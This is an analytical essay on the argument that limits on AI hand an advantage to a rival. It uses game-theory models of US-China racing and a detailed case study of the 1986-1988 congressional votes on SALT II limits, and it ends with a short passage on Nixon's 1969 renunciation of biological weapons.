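# The argument that limits on AI hand advantage to a rival, and why it persuades whether or not the rival is bound

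## What the argument says and what it means for a rival to be bound

The competitive-disadvantage argument is the claim that a country should reject a limit on itself because the limit would give a rival an advantage. Politicians and companies have used it against arms treaties, climate agreements and privacy laws. They now use it against rules on artificial intelligence (AI), where the country is usually the United States and the rival is China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said on September 15, 2026 that if the United States paused AI development, it would give up its lead over China. Reuters reported the remark, and Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relayed it in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Johnson added that AI companies can regulate themselves, so he was objecting to a binding constraint, meaning a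 limit that a law, treaty or order makes compulsory, and not to voluntary pledges.

To get from "this limit costs us something" to "reject it", the argument needs four premises:

1. The limit would slow the home side down.
2. The home side's position relative to the rival matters greatly.
3. The rival will not slow down as much.
4. The loss of position outweighs the harm that the limit would prevent.

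Speakers seldom state all four. Johnson's sentence leaves the weighing of harms unspoken, for example. Each premise can also fail while the others stand.

Some limits don't slow anyone very much. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, gives the example of credit cards. In 1974 Congress capped what American cardholders owed for fraudulent charges. The payment networks, which now bore the losses, built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect unusual spending. But the cap was an ordinary consumer rule. A moratorium is designed to slow development, so it is much safer to assume a slowdown in that case.

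How much relative position matters depends on the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examined the case for racing to superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. It found that the case assumes a decisive military advantage, with whoever builds superintelligence first able to dominate everyone else, including nuclear powers. If capability instead improves gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity, and a short delay matters far less.

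Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how beliefs about the rival affect the weighing of harms. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build, because 10 is less than 20. Anything that credibly lowered the Chinese risk below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

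### Four conditions of the rival

Only the premise that the rival will slow down less should depend on what binds the rival. The rival can be in any of four situations.

An unbound rival faces no compulsory limit of the relevant kind. The argument applies most naturally to such a rival. In 2023, Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quoted a Microsoft executive who did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had decided to. But an unbound rival may be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of advanced chips, so showing that a rival is unbound does not quite establish the premise.

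A rival may instead be bound by its own laws. This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because the rival's government can repeal those laws whenever it likes, and they may not restrict the capability at issue. Nonzero, a newsletter arguing against the executive, pointed out that China had just released AI rules stricter than anything under discussion in America. It conceded that Beijing might want the rules more to keep research under central control than to slow it, but guessed that central control would slow it anyway.

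When the same agreement binds both sides, the premise looks false at first. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty that divided Congress between 1986 and 1988, set equal limits for both countries. An opponent of such a deal can still argue that equal limits have unequal effects, or rely more on the premise that relative position matters.

In the last case, the rival is bound but suspected of cheating. Opponents of limits can still argue that the rival will not slow down, but the dispute is now about evidence, and so about verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps to a limit.

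None of these conditions affects whether the limit slows the home side. They affect the weighing of harms only indirectly, as in the example of the 10 and 20 percent risks.

The form of the home side's own limit also matters. A side accepts a unilateral constraint whatever its rival does, while a conditional constraint binds it only as long as the rival keeps to the same limit. The executive's objection is to unilateral constraints, and it has much less force against conditional ones, provided the home side can see what the rival is doing.

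### Two games

Two small games show exactly how the argument depends on the rival. Each side either limits itself or races, and higher payoffs are better. Each pair lists the home side's payoff first, and the "difference" columns give the home side's payoff minus the rival's.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Difference | Assurance game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3, 3 | 0 | 4, 4 | 0 |
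| Home side races, rival limits | 4, 0 | +4 | 3, 0 | +3 |
| Home side limits, rival races | 0, 4 | −4 | 0, 3 | −3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, before anything is subtracted from the payoffs, a side whose rival limits gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If the rival races, that side gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. Racing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by limiting. Learning that the rival has bound itself to limit does not change this, because racing still brings 4 rather than 3.

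In the assurance game, which many authors call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a side whose rival limits gets 4 by limiting and 3 by racing. If the rival races, that side gets 0 by limiting and 1 by racing. The right choice therefore depends on what the rival will do, and a credible sign that the rival is bound makes limiting the better choice.

A conditional constraint can lead both sides to limit in either game. If the home side limits only when the rival does, and the rival knows it, the outcomes where only one side limits are no longer possible. The rival then chooses between both sides limiting, which gives it 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the assurance game, and both sides racing, which gives it 1 in either game.

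Which game describes AI? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, derived a condition. Let *A* be the value of developing artificial general intelligence first (a system that can stand in for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks), *B* the value of coming second, and *c* a cost that falls on both countries if either one accelerates. Let *x*, which is below one half, be the chance that a cautious country still finishes first against an accelerating one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

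(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if the inequality runs the other way. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the left side equals 2. A shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 gives an assurance game.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar threshold with a simpler argument. If the rival pauses, building is a gamble between winning and catastrophe, and it stops being worthwhile once catastrophe is likely enough. That threshold is a 10 percent chance if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if it is only equally bad.

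The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much a rival's restraint is worth. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and it measures the harm from catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. When two countries are level, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lowest level the paper plots, the formulas imply that a country should pause alongside a pausing rival once the harm reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Against a racing rival, it should pause only once the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. In the wide range between those thresholds, whether a country should pause depends on whether its rival does. Both thresholds depend on the assumed 15 percent risk, which comes from surveys of AI researchers that showed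 wide disagreement, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

### Scoring by relative gains

So far each side has cared only about its own payoff. The premise that relative position matters suggests scoring each side by its relative gains, which are its gains measured against the rival's. The simplest measure is the subtraction in the table.

This scoring gives the two games the same structure. If the rival limits, racing scores +4 or +3 and limiting scores 0. If the rival races, racing scores 0 and limiting scores −4 or −3. Racing is now the best choice in both games, including the one where mutual trust had been enough. A deal that binds both sides equally scores 0, and so does a race. The 3 or 4 points that each side would have earned from the deal cancel out because the rival earns them too.

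This gives one exact reason to oppose an equal limit. If each side subtracts the other's payoff from its own, whatever one gains the other loses, so no agreement can leave both better off than a race would. The leader has even less reason to sign. Suppose a race would end at 2 for the leader and 1 for the follower. A deal worth 3 to each raises both payoffs, but the leader's margin falls from 1 to 0. A deal that preserved the margin, say 4 and 3, would leave the follower as far behind as before. Salib (2026) describes this obstacle for the follower in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

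Pure subtraction is an extreme assumption, and milder ones give different results. *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024) ranks outcomes by relative position first and uses absolute payoffs only to break ties. This turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so each player is still tempted to cheat. But both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they would have reason to sign a deal that neither could break.

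A side might also subtract only a fraction *w* of the rival's payoff. In the assurance game above, mutual limits are then worth 4 − 4*w*, while racing against a limiting rival is still worth 3, because the rival's payoff is zero. Racing becomes the better choice once *w* exceeds one quarter, which is a fairly weak concern with relative position. If racing against a limiting rival were worth 1 instead of 3, *w* would have to exceed three quarters.

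Political scientists have argued over how far this goes. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that a concern with relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. He argued that it matters much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. For AI, the greater importance of relative gains between only two competitors probably helps opponents of limits, since they nearly always describe the race as one between America and China alone. How heavily governments weigh their relative position is an empirical question that the algebra cannot settle.

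### What the games leave out

Subtracting one country's payoff from the other's also hides harm that falls on both. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, an accelerating country and its cautious rival both bear the cost *c*, so the subtraction cancels it. With the numbers used earlier, the accelerating country comes out ahead by 4 whether *c* is 1 or 1,000. Someone who judges AI policy only by the lead over China has therefore, without noticing, given a shared catastrophe zero weight, which few people would defend if asked.

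Some harm falls only on the country that declines to limit itself. Nonzero's second reply to the Microsoft executive was that hasty deployment might throw America into disorder while a more cautious China stayed stable, which would be a defeat even if all that matters is how America fares relative to China.

The table also leaves out cheating. It treats "both limit" as an outcome that the two sides can simply choose, but real governments must infer what the other is doing. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) listed the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. How much an undetected cheat would gain also matters. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others gains little. In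 a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party, would be too easy and too rewarding.

Verification is only a partial answer to that worry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. An agreement that only lets each side observe the other may do poorly, because a party can still defect suddenly while being watched. Observation makes punishment possible when the two sides interact repeatedly, but Abraham and colleagues doubt that the standard theory of repeated games applies directly, since the arrival of artificial general intelligence would end the game.

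Finally, the games treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, noting that an American governing party also wants to keep the presidency, and its short-term interest may conflict with the country's long-term one. Companies have their own interests too. Navigating AI Risks records that Mark Zuckerberg, at a hearing on privacy, warned Congress about falling behind Chinese competitors in facial recognition. It also records that in 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Facebook's parent company cited American technological leadership against antitrust bills. A firm that stands to lose from a limit has a reason to make the argument whether or not its premises hold, though that motive does not make the premises false.

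### Whether the argument is sound and whether it wins

Judging whether the argument is sound means checking whether its four premises are true of a particular limit at a particular time. That requires evidence about the burden the limit imposes, the rival's conduct and the harm at stake. Whether the argument wins votes is a separate question, and the evidence for it is roll calls, polls and what legislators say they found persuasive.

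The argument can be sound and still lose because voters care more about the harm than about the rival. It can also win when it is unsound because, as Roussel and colleagues observe, governments act on the payoffs they perceive, which may not be the actual ones. A legislator may vote against a limit after hearing that China is racing ahead, without ever learning that Chinese law already restricts the same thing. Another may know about the Chinese law and still vote against the limit because they will accept nothing less than a lead, and the voting record would look the same in both cases.

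## SALT II: equal limits on both sides and the votes of 1986 to 1988

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) is a hard case for the competitive-disadvantage argument, because its main ceilings were the same for both countries. Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. The US Senate never voted on it, but both governments said they were keeping to its limits. From 1986 to 1988, Congress voted repeatedly on whether to make those limits compulsory for the United States. Opponents lost most of the votes, but more than a third of the members voting sided with them every time, and the limits never became law.

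### Equal numbers, unequal missiles

The demand for equal limits came from Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State and a critic of SALT I. That agreement, approved in 1972, had accepted a Soviet lead of three to two in intercontinental missiles, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's broadcast *The United States and SALT* (1979). The Nixon administration thought that American strengths elsewhere made up for this. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) listed them as multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and better technology. Jackson argued that nobody can freeze technology, so in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". The Senate approved SALT I with his amendment requiring the next treaty to set equal limits.

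Jackson's second standard was throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. In remarks from August 1972 collected by Arms Control Wonk (2009), he asked for equal numbers of launchers "taking into account of throw-weight". Two countries can have the same number of launchers but very different payloads, and the heaviest missiles were Soviet. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports the American worry that missiles with such huge payloads might threaten American missiles even inside reinforced launch sites.

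SALT II met the standard on numbers. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline at Vladivostok in November 1974. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* gives each side's limits as 2,400 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) and 1,320 systems with multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. In the text Carter signed, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the 2,400 limit was to fall to 2,250 from January 1981. Bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles also counted toward the 1,320, which became important in 1986.

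The two governments declared their forces as of November 1, 1978, in a document that the Federation of American Scientists has posted. Adding up the categories shows how equal ceilings would have affected two forces of different sizes.

| Declared on November 1, 1978 | United States | Soviet Union | Equal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 | |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 | |
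| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | |
| All delivery vehicles | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,400, then 2,250 |
| Missile launchers with multiple warheads | 1,046 | 704 | 1,320, counting bombers with cruise missiles |

To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 delivery vehicles and the United States only 34. But the ceiling on systems with multiple warheads favored the Soviet Union, leaving it room for 616 more and the United States room for 274. Ronald Reagan later complained about this in an August 1986 letter, held by the Reagan Library (1986). He wrote that Soviet ballistic missile warheads had increased from about 5,000 to more than 9,000 since the signing.

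Critics also objected that the ceilings left out the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that they thought could reach the United States. Moscow had a similar complaint about American "forward-based systems", the nuclear weapons stationed close to Soviet territory. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* mentions a Soviet proposal to include these weapons, but the Vladivostok totals did not count them. When two arsenals differ this much, either side can find a measure by which an equal treaty puts it at a disadvantage.

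The real disagreement was over how much such gaps mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* set out each camp's assumptions. Supporters thought the two arsenals were essentially equal in power, so small disparities between their parts did not matter. Opponents thought the United States was slipping into inferiority, so even disparities that looked marginal mattered. They also doubted that Moscow shared the American interest in limiting arms at all. Only this last doubt concerns whether the Soviet Union would restrain itself, and the opponents' other concerns would remain even if it kept every clause of the treaty.

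### The Senate in 1979

Carter hoped for a quick treaty that would open the way to deep cuts, but political, technical and military obstacles stopped him, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). By May 1979 Jackson and Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, were both predicting that the Senate would amend the treaty. Papers Past's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* pointed out that an amendment would almost certainly mean long new talks with Moscow.

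The administration had a fairly good answer to the fear that the Soviets would cheat. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the treaty made Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it the Soviets would be free to conceal more. The White House welcomed the finding in a statement kept by The American Presidency Project. If the committee was right, fear of Soviet deception was a reason to ratify. The finding could not reassure people who believed that Washington was already hiding what it knew. In September 1979 Hillsdale College's periodical *Imprimis* printed a speech on that theme, *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. The speaker, who was preparing for the Senate debate, also refused to judge the treaty apart from Soviet activity in Africa and Southeast Asia and Moscow's use of Cuban forces, an objection that no missile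 count could answer.

In late October, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reported that the treaty had got past what might be its last big obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee, and that Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, was inclined to support it. The Armed Services Committee was hostile. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, a newspaper story from the same autumn, reported that opponents had leaked a sharply critical draft report by the committee's staff, which had no official standing. But Edward Rowny, a general who had taken part in the talks and came out against the treaty, remembered a committee report with the same message. In *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, he said the report listed more than a dozen serious errors that needed correcting before the committee would vote for the treaty.

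Rowny estimated that SALT II had about 55 votes in the Senate. That was a majority, but the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 opponents were enough to block it.

In late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration. Rowny thought it had already been "dead in the water" for months. He opposed the treaty, which makes his judgment somewhat less reliable, and the delays that autumn also had other causes, including a tax bill scheduled ahead of it. The invasion made senators less willing to approve any agreement with Moscow, though it didn't change either side's launchers or anyone's ability to count them.

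### Keeping to an unratified treaty

Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed" but observed its limits for more than five years. His administration had pledged not to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed comparable restraint. No treaty was in force, so the Soviet Union was bound only loosely. Each government voluntarily held back on the understanding that the other would too. The measures in Congress would have required the United States to comply with the limits.

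Conservatives had by then spent years collecting Soviet violations. In November 1985 Steve Symms, a Republican senator from Idaho, sent Reagan a list of them (Symms, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*). He objected above all to the SS-25, a new mobile missile. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and critics counted the SS-25 as a second. Symms added that the Soviets might have gone above the 2,504 delivery vehicles they had in 1979 and were "grossly exceeding" the 2,250 ceiling. That last charge was weaker than it sounded, because the treaty requiring the drop to 2,250 had never entered into force, and whether exceeding the ceiling was a violation depended on what exactly the Soviets had promised to observe in the meantime.

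On May 27, 1986, Reagan decided that SALT would no longer set the size of American forces. Of the reasons he gave in his August letter, only one depended on what the Soviets did, which was that they had violated the treaty. The others were that the Senate had never ratified it, that it would have expired by then even if ratified, and that it was flawed.

### What counted as Soviet compliance

The House responded within a month. These are the main floor votes that followed. In votes to set aside, remove or change a measure, a "no" supported the limits as their sponsors had written them.

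| Date | Chamber | Question | Vote | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, 1986 | House | Broomfield: observe all provisions as long as the Soviets do | 187–222 | survive unchanged |
| June 19, 1986 | House | Observe the numerical sublimits as long as the Soviets do | 256–145 | pass |
| August 12, 1986 | House | Broomfield: ban excess weapons once the Soviets comply with all provisions | 199–214 | survive unchanged |
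| August 15, 1986 | House | Strip out the Dicks funding ban and three other arms amendments | 163–247 | survive |
| May 6, 1987 | House | Dicks: ban funds for excess weapons unless the President verifies a Soviet excess | 245–181 | pass |
| May 20, 1987 | House | Broomfield: suspend limits if the Soviets break an arms agreement | 172–247 | survive unchanged |
| October 1, 1987 | Senate | Set aside the Bumpers limits | 44–55 | survive |
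| October 2, 1987 | Senate | Adopt the Bumpers limits | 57–41 | pass |
| April 27, 1988 | House | Adopt the Dicks limits again | 240–174 | pass |
| May 11, 1988 | Senate | Set aside the Bumpers limits | 51–45 | fail |

The House passed House Concurrent Resolution 350 on June 19 by a margin of 111 votes (Voteview, 1986), but it had no legal force. According to its title, the President was to stay within the "numerical sublimits" of SALT for as long as Moscow did the same (Congressional Record, 1986). Sublimits are the ceilings on particular classes of weapon, such as the 1,320.

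The administration attacked this limit as a gift to the rival, even though the limit was conditional and the administration accepted the principle behind it. "U.S. restraint requires Soviet reciprocity and compliance," Reagan (1986) wrote in *Statement of Administration Policy* the day before the vote. He added that the Soviet Union had not complied, so the condition for American restraint had already failed. Both sides in the House debate could therefore say that they favored restraint only in return for restraint, but they disagreed about which promises the Soviet Union had to keep.

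William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, turned this into an amendment. According to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 603* (1986), it would have had the President observe "all of the provisions" for as long as the Soviets did the same. The amendment nominally covered more limits than the resolution did, but in practice it would have imposed none, because the administration had already found the Soviets in breach of some provisions. It lost by 35 votes.

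Some members evidently liked both versions. The resolution got 256 votes, but only 222 members had voted against Broomfield's amendment, so at least 34 of the resolution's supporters had either voted for his stricter test or missed that vote.

There is a decent case for Broomfield's test, because a treaty is a package, and a country that keeps the clauses it finds easy while breaking the rest gains something from each breach. But the House's version covered only the sublimits, which the United States would keep in return for the Soviets doing the same. The sublimits were also comparatively easy to check. Counting launchers takes some interpretation, but much less than deciding whether a missile is a new type.

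The House returned to the question in August, when Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed to deny funds for deployments above the treaty's levels. Broomfield offered a competing ban that would apply only "at such time as" the Soviet Union complied with all provisions of SALT II, in the wording of Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 740* (1986). This time he came close, and would have won if eight members had changed sides. The House adopted the Dicks amendment in a vote that the index in GovInfo's *Votes in House* lists on the same day, three pages later in the Record. Three days afterwards Republicans tried to remove it from the defense bill, together with amendments on nuclear testing, anti-satellite weapons and chemical weapons. They lost by 84 votes, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > House > Vote 766* (1986), but because the motion covered four subjects,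 the margin is only a rough measure of opinion on SALT II.

The later Dicks amendment, from May 1987, shows the contrast with Broomfield most clearly. Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1987) describes a ban on funds for weapons that violated SALT II "unless the President can verify" that the Soviets had exceeded its limits. Broomfield's August text lifted the American limit until the Soviets proved fully compliant, while Dicks's kept it in place until the President could show that they had gone over. Evidence of a suspicious new missile and a launcher count within the ceiling would therefore free the United States under Broomfield's text but bind it under Dicks's.

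Broomfield tried a third time two weeks later, with a motion to send the bill back to committee. The motion called for a provision that would allow nuclear tests and suspend the SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limits if the Soviets failed to comply with an arms agreement (Voteview, 1987). It lost by 75 votes. The motion's wider scope and Reagan's own breach of the limits in the meantime may each help explain the bigger margin.

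### Reykjavik and the 131st bomber

The House limits of August 1986 still had to get through the Senate, whose bill had no binding arms control in it. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Defense Bill Loaded With Arms Curbs* summarized the White House's objection that Congress would be giving the Soviets concessions they wanted before negotiations had begun. The June statement had already warned that the resolution could give Moscow "an excuse to avoid serious bargaining". On this view, a limit is a bargaining chip, and a country that adopts it by statute gets nothing in return. The objection applies whether the rival cheats or complies, provided there are talks to protect.

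At the end of August, Moscow arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter, on spying charges. In the Los Angeles Times article *House Democrats to Press for Passage of Bill on SALT II Compliance*, Dicks admitted that the affair "hurts us". Many House members were dismayed that it had moved congressional opinion more than the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in 1983, which killed 269 people. As with Afghanistan, Soviet behavior weakened the case for limits even though it had no bearing on whether the Soviets were complying with them.

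After Reagan announced a meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, House Democrats feared he would blame them for undermining the talks, and on the eve of the meeting they gave up the binding clause. The bill kept a nonbinding request to observe the treaty. "Without a summit, we might have won on SALT II," Dicks said. The Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats Give In to Reagan on Arms Control* paraphrased Reagan as saying that a pledge to keep to SALT II would have been a unilateral concession. This makes more sense as a point about bargaining, since the Soviets would have offered nothing new in return, than as a description of a limit that both countries had been observing, at least by the count of launchers.

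Late that year the United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 with its 131st B-52 bomber equipped to carry cruise missiles. If that bomber was the first weapon over the limit, missiles with multiple warheads filled the other 1,190 places, and the Air Force could have kept the bomber within the treaty by having one of those missiles' launchers retired. Eight more bombers followed by May 1987. By October the country was 15 over the limit, or about one percent.

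The limit therefore did very little to restrict the US military, and the premise that it would slow the home side down was weak. Reagan publicly gave a different reason, that he was responding to Soviet violations, which is how a conditional constraint is supposed to work. But Dicks questioned the timing, because Reagan had observed the treaty for the first five years of his presidency while making much the same accusations.

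### The binding votes of 1987

Democrats felt cheated because they had dropped their clause to help Reagan in Iceland and he had then broken the limit in November. In April 1987 the House voted 208 to 178 for an emergency spending bill that would force him back under it. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, told the House that it was putting "leg irons around our negotiators in Geneva", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Press for Arms Pacts*. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that Reagan had been "on the eve of an agreement since 1982". But Reagan was right about the talks this time, and by the following spring the Senate was reviewing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he had concluded with Gorbachev.

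The Senate Appropriations Committee removed the clause by a vote of 13 to 12. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, cast the deciding vote. He explained during the roll call that the White House had told him Reagan would approve the bill without the clause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Cuts SALT Out of Money Bill*. His stated reason was to get the bill signed and did not involve the Soviets, which suggests that not every vote against the limits was a vote for the competitive-disadvantage argument.

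Party loyalty also makes it hard to tell how many votes the argument won. The Los Angeles Times' *House Moves to Force President to Abide by SALT II* reported that the May 6 vote was 245 to 181, with 224 Democrats and 21 Republicans in the majority and 153 Republicans and 28 Democrats in the minority. Nearly nine in ten members of each party voted together. Most of the 181 had probably heard the argument and agreed with it, but many would have voted with the President anyway.

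In the debate, opponents combined two arguments. One was that the amendment would let the Soviets widen an advantage they had gained by cheating. The other was that it would weaken the position of the negotiators, whom Hyde described as playing "a deadly game of poker" while Congress took away half their cards. Even if the first argument failed because the Soviets were within the launcher limits, the second would still apply.

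On October 1, 1987, Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, proposed that the Senate write the main SALT II limits into the defense bill, and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, moved to set the amendment aside. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 295* (1987) lists Warner as the sponsor of the motion, which failed. A Soviet missile test that week had helped Warner's case. The Soviets had fired a long-range missile with dummy warheads toward a target area a few hundred miles from Hawaii, and Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, and others argued that the test broke at least three provisions of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* reported that Warner called the vote a "thank-you note" to the Soviets for their violations. Byrd took offense and said he had signed no such note.

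Warner's phrase rests on a serious point about incentives. If one side keeps to a deal whatever the other does, the other learns that it can break the deal without consequence. But by Bumpers's account, his amendment would release Reagan if the administration could prove that the Soviets had exceeded the launcher limits. His supporters conceded that the Soviets had violated other parts of the treaty but said there was no evidence that they had violated those limits. A test flight does not increase the number of deployed launchers, so even a clear breach near Hawaii would not have met the amendment's condition for releasing Reagan.

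The Senate refused to set the amendment aside. Eight Republicans joined the Democrats in voting to keep it, and seven Democrats joined the Republicans in voting to set it aside. The 55 votes for the limits happened to match Rowny's estimate of the treaty's support in 1979, but this time a majority was enough. The Senate had supported a binding version for the first time, in the week when Soviet conduct looked worst.

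The next day the Senate adopted the limits by 57 to 41. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had voted against earlier versions on constitutional grounds, because he did not want to impose an unratified treaty on a president. He voted for this one because it never mentioned the treaty. The Senate also agreed, by 97 to 0, that Reagan had no obligation to abide by SALT II unless the Senate ratified it. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Passes Defense Bill With Unprecedented Curbs* reported that Nunn saw no conflict between the two votes, since the Bumpers limits were now simply American law.

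### Turning the argument round

In his most interesting reply, Bumpers accepted that relative position mattered. He said SALT II protected the United States more than the Soviet Union because Soviet missile production lines were still running, so the Soviets could take advantage sooner if both countries dropped the limits. Dicks had made the same point to the House in May, saying "the Soviets can add offensive capability a lot faster than we can." A member who cared only about the American position relative to the Soviet Union could therefore vote for the limits.

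Even someone who cares only about relative gains should prefer equal limits to an arms race that would end with the Soviets ahead. This reply depends on the claim that the Soviets would outbuild the United States without limits, which Reagan had already disputed. In an August 1986 letter, he wrote that the Soviets "would not necessarily expand their forces significantly" beyond what the administration already projected under SALT II, because they had more than enough weapons for any reasonable military purpose.

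In the letter, Reagan was defending his own decision and estimating Soviet intentions, while Bumpers and Dicks were talking about capacity. Both could be right, since a country can have open production lines and no plan to use them. But the letter was also awkward for Reagan's own side, because he expected no appreciable growth in American forces either and promised not to deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviets had, unless the threat changed significantly. If neither side was going to build much more, the limits barely restrained the United States, and the disadvantage that opponents feared had to have another source, such as the loss of bargaining power or the example set by tolerating violations.

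No one knows how many votes the production-line reply changed. It probably helped members who were inclined to support the limits and wanted to sound tough on Moscow. Nunn's stated reason for changing his vote was about the treaty's name.

### A veto threat, a compromise and the vote of 1988

Reagan promised to veto any bill with the limits in it. In his statement of October 2 (Reagan Library, 1987), he gave the usual reason, that the amendments would undermine the negotiators in Geneva "at a particularly crucial time", and also cited the missile tests. He could count on a large minority to sustain the veto. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, which would have been 284 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate at the attendance on the days the limits were voted on. The limits had received 245 and 57. The comparison is approximate because an override would have been a vote on the whole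 defense bill, but the gap was wide. Democrats also had leverage, since Reagan needed a defense bill of some kind.

They settled in November. The final bill limited long-range American nuclear weapons to existing levels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Force Reagan to Abide by Arms Treaties*, and the Senate adopted the whole package by 86 to 9, as Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 384* (1987) shows. Opponents of binding limits had accepted one, and both sides gained something. Congress stopped the arsenal from growing further, and Reagan did not have to undo his breach of SALT II or return to the treaty, which he had renounced.

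The House voted for the SALT II limits again on April 27, 1988, by 240 to 174. By now the debate had little to do with Soviet violations. Reagan was about to visit Moscow, the two governments had agreed in principle to halve their long-range arsenals, and the main Republican complaint was that the limits would spoil a successful negotiation. John Kasich, an Ohio Republican, argued that a president who had won real reductions by negotiating from strength should keep his freedom to bargain. Hyde called the arms control amendments "unilateral disarmament of a benign but nonetheless serious sort". He had also opposed the limits earlier, when his party's main complaint was that the Soviets cheated.

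Two weeks later the Senate set Bumpers's limits aside. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 549* (1988) lists Nunn as the sponsor of the motion, seven months after he had voted for similar limits. Members of both parties expected to repeat the compromise of 1987 while they waited for a new president, which probably made another fight over SALT II look pointless to senators in the middle. The Senate had passed the earlier limits in the week of the missile test near Hawaii, and it set Bumpers's aside when relations with Moscow were better than at any time since the treaty's signing.

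## Biological weapons in 1969: giving up a weapon without a promise from the rival

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses and other living agents to infect people, animals or crops. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. It belonged to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of such weapons in war, but no agreement stopped it from making and storing them, so in that respect it was an unbound rival. American intelligence agencies already suspected that it was developing them. The competitive-disadvantage argument should have been at its strongest in this case, but it was easily rejected.

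Nixon renounced incapacitating as well as lethal biological agents, ordered plans for disposing of the existing stocks and confined research to defense. This unilateral constraint bound American agencies because the President had ordered it, although a later president could have reversed the order. Under *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, however, the United States renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and kept a stock to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

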